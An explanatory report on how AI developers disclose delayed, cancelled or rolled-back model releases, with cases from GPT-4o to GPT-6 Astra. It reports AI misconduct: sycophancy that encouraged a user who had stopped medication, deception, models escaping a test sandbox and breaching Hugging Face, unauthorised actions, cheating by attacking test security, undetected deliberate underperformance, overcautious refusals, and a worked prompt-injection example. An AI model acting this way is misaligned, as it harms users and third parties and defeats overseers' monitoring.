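# Should AI developers publicly explain delayed or rolled back model releases?

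## What is there to explain when a model is delayed or rolled back?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, because the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). AI developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether they owe the public an explanation in such cases, and how full it should be.

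These models are large neural networks that write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable ones and change them often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Some updates go wrong, and some models are never released to the public.

### From candidate to general release

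OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after rolling back a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, describes the usual steps for producing a candidate for release. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining. They train it further on good example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely.

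OpenAI then tests the candidate in several ways. Fixed sets of questions measure its mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff spend hours talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests check for harmful answers, and some are blocking, meaning that a model that fails them does not launch. In 2025, OpenAI mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch. The company also checks whether its most powerful models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how they use it.

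Employees may use a model well before customers do, and by 2026 that stage had a gate of its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one OpenAI shelved, mentions a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. (Alignment is, roughly, whether a model does what its developers and users intend.)

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-6 Astra in steps. On September 3, 2026, the model went to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The early access was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities, as Semafor noted in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Release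 means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether to everyone or to selected customers, so all of these steps count as release, as does the small A/B test.

Developers keep changing a model after general release, and sometimes they also revise its system card, the document they publish with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Nineteen days after launch, OpenAI corrected some health-test scores in the GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) because it had misconfigured the test.

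### Five decisions that interrupt the sequence

A **delay** moves a planned release to a later date, whether or not the developer announces it. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because, it told Axios, it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them, uses "critical" to mean, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to disclose that delay, but a developer that has never named a date can put a model off for months without anyone outside noticing. This makes it hard to write a rule about explaining delays, because someone would have to decide which internal plans count.

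A **cancellation** is a decision never to release a particular model version. It can be hard to distinguish from a delay, since the next version may carry over most of the same work. News reports described the GPT-6.1 Astra decision both ways. Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, wrote that the company was delaying it.

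The next two decisions come after release. A **withdrawal** ends access to a model that people outside the developer were already using. A **rollback** replaces the released version with an earlier one, so users still have a model to work with. Developers can sometimes contain a fault with milder measures instead. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists blocking particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, switching off features and prohibiting certain uses, with full shutdown as the most extreme option.

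A **training pause** stops or postpones the training of a model. It is a different decision from delaying a release, but reporters easily confuse the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several separate decisions in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of other new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the release and on internal use, but mistakenly applied the six-week training delay to them. Nolan (2026), in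 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay as a pause in a release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that the current Claude models stayed available throughout.

The difference affects what a developer can explain. A late start to pretraining probably means a late release, but the developer has no failed test to report because no model exists yet.

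One case from 2026 doesn't fit the categories well. During an internal test that summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key part, and OpenAI later deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). Cancellation is the closest category, since no customer had been using the model and there was no announced release to delay. But unlike most cancelled products, this model had already affected an outside company.

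### Why developers do it

A developer may delay or roll back a model because of a safety fault, where the model behaves badly, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the model or bypass its safeguards (a jailbreak). The new model may perform no better than the one it was meant to replace. The developer may also run short of computing power, because running the model uses chips it also wants for training and other products. Commercial events, such as a rival's launch or a share sale, may affect the timing. A court, a regulator or another part of government may also demand the delay or rollback.

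A delay or rollback can have several of these reasons at once. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic gave two reasons for its November training pause, the security of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the quality of its alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. One reason can also lead to another. OpenAI wrote that the misalignment monitoring it added to GPT-6 Astra came at "significant compute cost", so a developer that delays a launch to add safeguards could also be waiting for chips.

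Commercial motives are the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic for several weeks, while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the two as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. The safety reasons may still be true, since both pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. But they may not be the only reasons, and a reader who has only the announcement can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

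### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer runs a new model through 1,000 simulated office tasks and finds that in 31 of them it deletes files nobody asked it to touch. The developer's own limit is 5. (The numbers are invented.) It postpones the release, and it could then tell the public progressively more:

1. **That it has taken a decision.** The release has moved.
2. **The kind of reason.** The problem concerns safety, as opposed to cost or the calendar.
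3. **The specific fault.** The model sometimes deletes files without permission.
4. **The test results and the threshold missed.** It did so in 31 tasks of 1,000, and the limit is 5.
5. **What must change before release.** The developer will retrain the model and release it once a repeat of the test gives 5 or fewer.

Real statements skip some of these levels. When Amodei wrote about the paused launches, he named the part that fell short, the misuse classifiers, and said that release would wait until they improved. This covers parts of levels 3 and 5 but omits level 4, since it gives no score or threshold. Without level 4, a condition for release tends to depend on the developer's own state of mind. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the training pause "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". OpenAI, after a further training pause in September, said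 it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported. It is harder for an outsider to check whether a company is satisfied than whether a model deleted files in 31 tasks.

A higher-level explanation is not always more useful to the reader. Someone who needs to know whether a tool will work on Monday will get much more use from a prompt level 1 explanation than from a table of scores that arrives a month later.

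### Who would use the information

**Users** need to plan around a delay or rollback. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer restricts access to a misused model, emails all customers, and separately contacts those in safety-critical work to discuss switching to another system. This kind of planning requires only notice of the decision. If the hypothetical file-deleting model had already been on sale, its users would also want to know the specific fault, because they would have to check for missing files.

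**Affected third parties** are people or companies, such as Hugging Face, that aren't a model's customers but that it has harmed or may have harmed. Such a company wants to know how the model got in, what it accessed or changed, and whether the same route could be used again. Much of this information concerns nobody else, so a confidential report, which goes only to a regulator, an evaluator or an affected party, may serve the company better than a public explanation.

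Regulators could compare the test results with the threshold the developer had promised to respect. They could also ask other companies whether their models have the same fault, which a single developer has no power to do.

**Investors** would try to work out how the decision affects future sales, and they do not always react as badly as a developer might fear. By Nolan's account, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. It is hard to say how much of the rise reflected approval of the delay, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been going round the industry all weekend.

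**Rivals** might test their own models for the same problem, which would be good for everyone, or use the delay to get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even without technical details, competitors can work out from a date how long they have.

Attackers would treat a description of a specific fault as a suggestion for what to exploit. Its usefulness to them depends on whether they can still access a model with the fault, which depends largely on where the model runs.

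### Hosted models and published weights

The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Users send requests to those computers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. The table of access types in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes several forms of hosted access: an app, an interface through which other software sends requests, and a service that lets customers adapt the model to their own needs.

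The developer rolls back such a model by sending requests to an earlier version it has kept. Users install nothing and may not notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched. A rollback changes only what happens next, so it can't undo the effects of bad advice that someone has already followed or restore a deleted file.

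Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. No one can carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it.

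*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute models, and the businesses that build on them, as the main remaining points of control once a model's weights have been released. A platform can take a file down, which slows the spread of new copies but doesn't remove existing ones. The same document recommends considering staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. This helps only until the developer releases the weights.

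So almost everything depends on the decision made before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason for postponing an open-weight model in July 2025: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as The Hans India quoted in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The "indefinite" delay ended that August, when OpenAI published two open-weight models.

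A developer can lose control of a model it hosts. Someone who steals the weights can use them about as freely as someone who downloads a published model, which helps explain why Anthropic would delay training to improve its security. The AI Kill Switch Act, which reached Congress in July 2026, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A developer can't do any of these things to a copy on somebody else's computer.

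A public explanation matters more when the model's weights are public. Rolling back a hosted model protects its users even if they never hear about it. With published weights, the developer has to persuade people to stop using a file they already have. It doesn't know who most of them are, so it has to explain the problem publicly and in enough detail to convince them. But anyone with a copy who wants to exploit the fault can read the same explanation.

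## What have developers said after rolling back a model in use?

The longest public explanations of rollbacks are about hosted models whose faults users noticed before the developer admitted them. The best known is OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it released and rolled back within a week in April 2025. OpenAI explained the rollback briefly at first, then at length. Reporters later interviewed many of its staff, so readers can compare the company's account with another one.

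### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In the April 25 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models, OpenAI wrote that "subtle changes" made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

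Users complained almost at once that the model praised everything, a fault called sycophancy. Some examples were funny, such as its enthusiasm for joke business ideas, but others were not. One user reported telling the model that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

On Sunday, April 27, Sam Altman called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News reported. Late that night, as a quick patch, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The Decoder (2025) cited Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and a developer can't simply switch it off with instructions. On Monday OpenAI started the full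 rollback, which took about a day. Free users got the older version back first.

OpenAI explained the cause in its May 2 post. In reinforcement learning, it scores a model's answers with a weighted sum of several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

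Giving the thumbs signal more weight can push a model towards flattery even if each signal scores answers as before. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no real ones. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.4. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.

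OpenAI's "early assessment" was that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Each change had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it separately.

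### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, looked good because they measured other things. The A/B test also looked good because the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. This was weak evidence because the sycophancy came partly from training the model to win users' approval, which the A/B test also measured.

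Some of the expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but every metric was positive and OpenAI launched the update. In the post, it called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, is less favorable to the company. Four employees said the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but it attributed the launch only to "positive signals" from users.

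A bigger discrepancy concerns whether staff had noticed the problem before launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But someone who had read only OpenAI's post would probably conclude that nobody had identified sycophancy before launch.

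OpenAI also told users that they were back on a model with "more balanced" behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this model, a late-March version known internally as GG, was one of those Altman had just called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not tell users this. It chose GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This may have been a reasonable trade-off, but people who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice had more reason than most to want to know about it.

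### What the two posts disclosed

OpenAI published its short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The post does well on the first three of the five levels of disclosure. It says that OpenAI had rolled the update back, that the reason was the model's behaviour, and that the specific fault was flattery. It also attributes the flattery, in one sentence, to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gives nothing at level 4, and at level 5 it gives only intentions, such as "building more guardrails", that no outsider could check. OpenAI did not mention the testers' doubts or explain why its tests had missed the problem.

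Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025). He found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all, and said several journalists had already contacted him about the story. Three days after the first post, he was "delighted" with OpenAI's longer explanation, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem".

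The long post gives much more detail at level 3. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this could raise concerns about mental health. It also conceded that the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had made that point to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback.

The post still gives almost no information at level 4. OpenAI reported whether results were good or bad but gave no scores, and it could not report a missed threshold because it had not set one. It also did not publish the system prompt change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a post on X by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, saying that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". If so, the system prompt was part of the cause, but OpenAI's post mentions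 it only as part of the fix.

Level 5 doesn't fit a rollback well because the older version is already back in use. The closest equivalent is a statement of what must be true before the next update goes out. OpenAI made real commitments about this but didn't include numbers.

Willison most liked the explanation of how the developer came to miss the problem, which the five levels don't cover because they only describe what is wrong with a model. Companies that run large computer services write postmortems after outages, usually with a timeline, a cause and a list of changes. Willison has collected several, including one in which Amazon's cloud division traced a 14.5-hour disruption in October 2025 to the deletion of a single plan, which immediately removed all the internet addresses for a regional service. Readers have to take more of an AI postmortem on trust, because it is much harder to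 see when a model has stopped flattering people, as the return to GG suggests, than when a computer service is working again.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI mainly promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, invented facts and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. There is decent evidence that it has done this for deception. It has since put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its launch, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely over deception. This doesn't show whether flattery alone would stop a launch today.

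After the rollback, OpenAI promised that its release notes would announce even subtle changes and list known limitations. This promise is easier to check because the notes are public. Earlier notes had been poor. In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it didn't know how to describe the differences in detail.

OpenAI did list limitations at first. The June 7, 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode warns of lower audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. The entry for o3-pro three days later also has a section on limitations. None of the later entries up to August 18, 2026 has one, although several describe changes to the tone of ChatGPT's default models, the same kind of change that went wrong in April 2025. The descriptions of changes did improve. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI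 listed the teaser phrases that it was training a model to use less, such as "You'll never believe".

OpenAI has been less reliable about announcing changes when it makes them. On January 10, 2026, it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings and, by mistake, at a third meant for people who want longer reasoning. It didn't list the changes in its release notes until February 4, when it corrected the mistake. Some users therefore got less reasoning than they had asked for during those 25 days.

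Another lapse came on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) described how unhappy users were to lose it in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. OpenAI later brought the model back, and gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. In May 2026, it gave users of o3, another old model, 90 days' notice. OpenAI seems to be learning to communicate earlier, at least about retirements.

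Two other commitments are harder to assess. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and planned to let interested users try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase. The release notes contain no sign of the alpha phase. As for the tests, the Georgetown brief said in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

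### How others used the postmortem

The brief is also the clearest example of former officials using OpenAI's admissions against it. Its four authors had been senior technologists at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. They learned from OpenAI's own post that the company had no sycophancy test and had overruled its testers, and they took both as signs that it had released the update too soon.

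They then said they still wanted to know who had approved the launch, what score would have been good enough, and how OpenAI had told the people who received these responses that the responses might have been harmful. Both posts fall short on the last point because OpenAI addressed them to the general public. A person who had stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement needed a direct warning and might never read a company blog.

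The postmortem's role in the lawsuits over ChatGPT is less clear. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and quotes a conversation from March 28, 2025. In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother sues over her daughter's death by suicide in early July 2025. Neither date falls in the few days when HH was in use, so an account of what went wrong with HH can't settle either case.

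The May 2 post could still help a plaintiff prove what OpenAI knew and when. In it, two months before Alice Carrier died, the company publicly acknowledged that a sycophantic model could raise concerns about emotional over-reliance. But plaintiffs have other material. Carrier's lawyers quote an employee's admission that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), brought under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, contrasts OpenAI's advertising of ChatGPT as reliable and safe with examples of its errors. Even so, a company's lawyers might decide that being as frank as OpenAI was on May 2 isn't worth the risk.

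### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic has published two postmortems about Claude getting worse. The effect on users was much the same as with GPT-4o, but Anthropic had not replaced one model with another. The faults were in the infrastructure and instructions around the models, so the company corrected or reversed those without changing the models.

On September 9, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated notices, that one bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 since August 5 and that another bug had started on August 26. It said it had fixed both. On September 12 it promised a technical postmortem, which it published on September 17.

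By then Anthropic had found three faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Unlike OpenAI in its two posts, it also gave a figure for how many requests were affected. The description published the week before was "a small percentage", but according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

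Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power, but the company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. The suspicion returned in March 2026, when people complained about Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later it said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Anthropic published its full explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23.

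Anthropic traced the decline to three changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, so that users would wait less. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug made it happen at every later turn, and the model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
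- On April 16 it added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between uses of its tools. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

This is the most complete of the explanations here. It includes exact dates, the wording of the faulty instruction, a test result, and a statement that the interface other companies' software uses to reach Claude was unaffected. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which was at least some compensation. It promised changes specific enough for an employee or auditor to check, such as testing every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and having more staff use the same version as customers.

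Anthropic's claim that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is less convincing. The March 4 change was intentional, and the company's own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at the medium setting. Anthropic had thought the gain in speed was worth this, and had explained the change to users in a message inside the product. Whether the change counts as degrading the model depends on whether a user cared more about speed or intelligence.

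Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, yet the postmortem discusses delays and usage limits without mentioning a shortage of computing power. The technical causes it gives are probably right, but it also remains unclear how far scarce chips influenced the choices behind them.

Many customers were angrier about the wait than about the bugs. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity company TrustedSec, had told Forbes that his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He welcomed the attempt to fix it but told Fortune that "a month to get this out is crummy".

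### Grok and Gemini

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more conspicuous failure. On July 8, 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised late on July 11. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its explanation that the cause was an update to "a code path upstream" of the bot, active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model. Old code in that update had made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

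xAI therefore reached level 3 within four days, with a cause and a duration. But Musk soon complicated the story. On July 12, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote of having spent hours on the system prompt without success because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". It is hard to square this with a fault that had nothing to do with the model.

Outsiders could see Grok's instructions because xAI makes them public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could therefore report before the apology that xAI had told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. When xAI changed the prompts again the following week to deal with faults in the newer Grok 4, it shared the details on the code-hosting site GitHub. But with ChatGPT, people had to rely on a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he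 had extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and critics including Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped the app from generating images of people on February 22, about three weeks after launching the feature (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google withdrew one feature rather than rolling back a model, since it had no earlier version to restore.

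A day later, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but he gave no test results or threshold and didn't explain why Google's checks before launch had missed a problem that users found so easily.

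### How long users waited

| Case | Fault reached users | Developer's remedy | Full explanation | Days from fault to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images | Early February 2024 | February 22 | February 23 | About 21 |
| GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 27–29 | May 2 | 8 |
| Grok | July 7, 2025 | About 16 hours later | July 11 | 4 |
| Claude | August 5, 2025 | Early to mid-September | September 17 | 43 |
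| Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7–20 | April 23 | 50 |

Users waited longest for developers to confirm the faults that were hardest to see, which were also the ones where they most needed confirmation. When Grok praised Hitler, a screenshot was enough to show the fault, but a programmer can't easily prove that an assistant has become somewhat worse. Anthropic wrote that the early reports about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

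Public complaints also came before all five explanations, which makes it hard to know how much these companies would have volunteered. A smaller case, in which OpenAI's own monitoring caught the problem, gives a hint. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after its long post about GPT-4o, OpenAI rolled back an update it had made to another model, o4-mini, less than a week earlier. The release notes explained the rollback in a single sentence, attributing it to "an increase in content flags". OpenAI didn't say what kind of content it meant, how large the increase was, or whether people who had used the model that week should do anything.

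## What have developers said when they held a model back?

All five of those explanations came after users complained. Users can't complain about a model they have never used, so the public learns that a developer has held one back only if the company announces it or someone inside tells a reporter.

### Four delays in 2025

In January 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had been slow to launch Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, because of worries about prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a cheap hotel, and one hotel's page might contain invisible text telling the agent to forward the last ten messages in the user's email. Because the agent receives both the page and the user's request as text, it may follow the hidden instructions.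 A chatbot that did so would give a bad answer, but an agent with access to the user's email could send the messages.

OpenAI hadn't promised a release date for Operator, so it had no public delay to explain, and it gave no explanation. The system card it published at launch later that month gives the report some support. In one set of test attacks, the finished model still followed the hidden instructions about a quarter of the time, down from more than half before OpenAI added its defences. Those results might have led a careful company to wait, but OpenAI presented prompt injection as a risk of the product, not as the cause of a delay.

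OpenAI had to say something about delaying its open-weight model because Sam Altman had told the public when to expect it. In June 2025 he postponed it to later in the summer, writing that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer. In July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again, writing that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and "review high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take (quoted in PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, 2025).

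Both statements reach only level 2, the kind of reason. The June statement is close to an advertisement, since it tells readers that the model will be better than they thought but not what the researchers had done. The July statement is more useful, but Altman didn't say which areas were high-risk or what result would let the launch go ahead. The two reasons may also have overlapped. Analytics Insight cited unnamed sources who said a research breakthrough had contributed to the delay alongside the safety checks. This is weak evidence, but Altman's July post doesn't rule out an overlap.

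OpenAI gave some of the missing details when it released the model that August. It published a paper describing how its researchers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and had found that it still fell short of the company's "high" risk level. Altman presumably had tests like these in mind.

Meta said the least. In April 2025 it announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, while still training it. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was putting off the release until autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta gave no public reason for the delay and had not released Behemoth by the end of the year.

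Four delays are too few to prove much, but whether developers explained a delay doesn't seem to have depended on how serious the problem was. Prompt injection in an agent that can send email is a more concrete danger than anything Altman mentioned in July. The clearest difference is that Altman had publicly announced a date for the open-weight model and then had to take it back.

### Mythos, and models that only some people get

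In April 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but gave it to selected partners through a programme called Glasswing. This let the partners find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

Anthropic gave its reason when it announced the model, and it published a system card even though most readers couldn't use the model. In June it released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

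Other developers now do something similar. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Google's access scheme for vetted defenders alongside Glasswing, and points out that what an ordinary business can buy is therefore a step behind what the developers know their models can do. A duty to explain that applied only to delayed, cancelled or withdrawn releases would miss these arrangements, because a company can keep its strongest version from the general public for as long as it likes without doing any of those things.

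### GPT-6 Astra: the reasons first, the results later

OpenAI explained the delay of GPT-6 Astra in stages, eventually giving more detail than any developer gave about the other delays covered here. On August 7, 2026, it told Axios about the model's possible "critical" hacking abilities. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had also told the White House about the delay. At that point, the public knew what kind of reason was behind the delay and what the specific worry was, but had no test results.

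OpenAI published the results 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also gives the full definition of "critical." A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra also did well on that test, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise with experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI concluded that the model was critical.

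The company then gave figures for the safeguards it had built during the delay. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and deliberately included a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their usual safeguards, so these figures describe how the models behave on their own, not what a customer would see.

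This covers most of level 4, but OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate it required before release. At 91.5%, about one jailbreak request in twelve gets past the model itself, though other filters may catch some of those. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI had aimed for 90%, had hoped for 99%, or had set no figure. The threshold for critical hacking ability was also less settled than it looked, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

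OpenAI published its figures two days before launch, once it believed the model was ready, so its explanation of the delay was also an argument for the release. The OpenAI safety overview that came with the launch did report that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that when testers pushed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Even so, accounts of delayed models that have since launched cover only models the developer eventually judged ready.

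### The training pauses of summer 2026

Two sets of accidents led to that summer's training pauses. The first was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment while working on ExploitGym, a hacking test. The second was a pair of incidents at Anthropic, reported later that month. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

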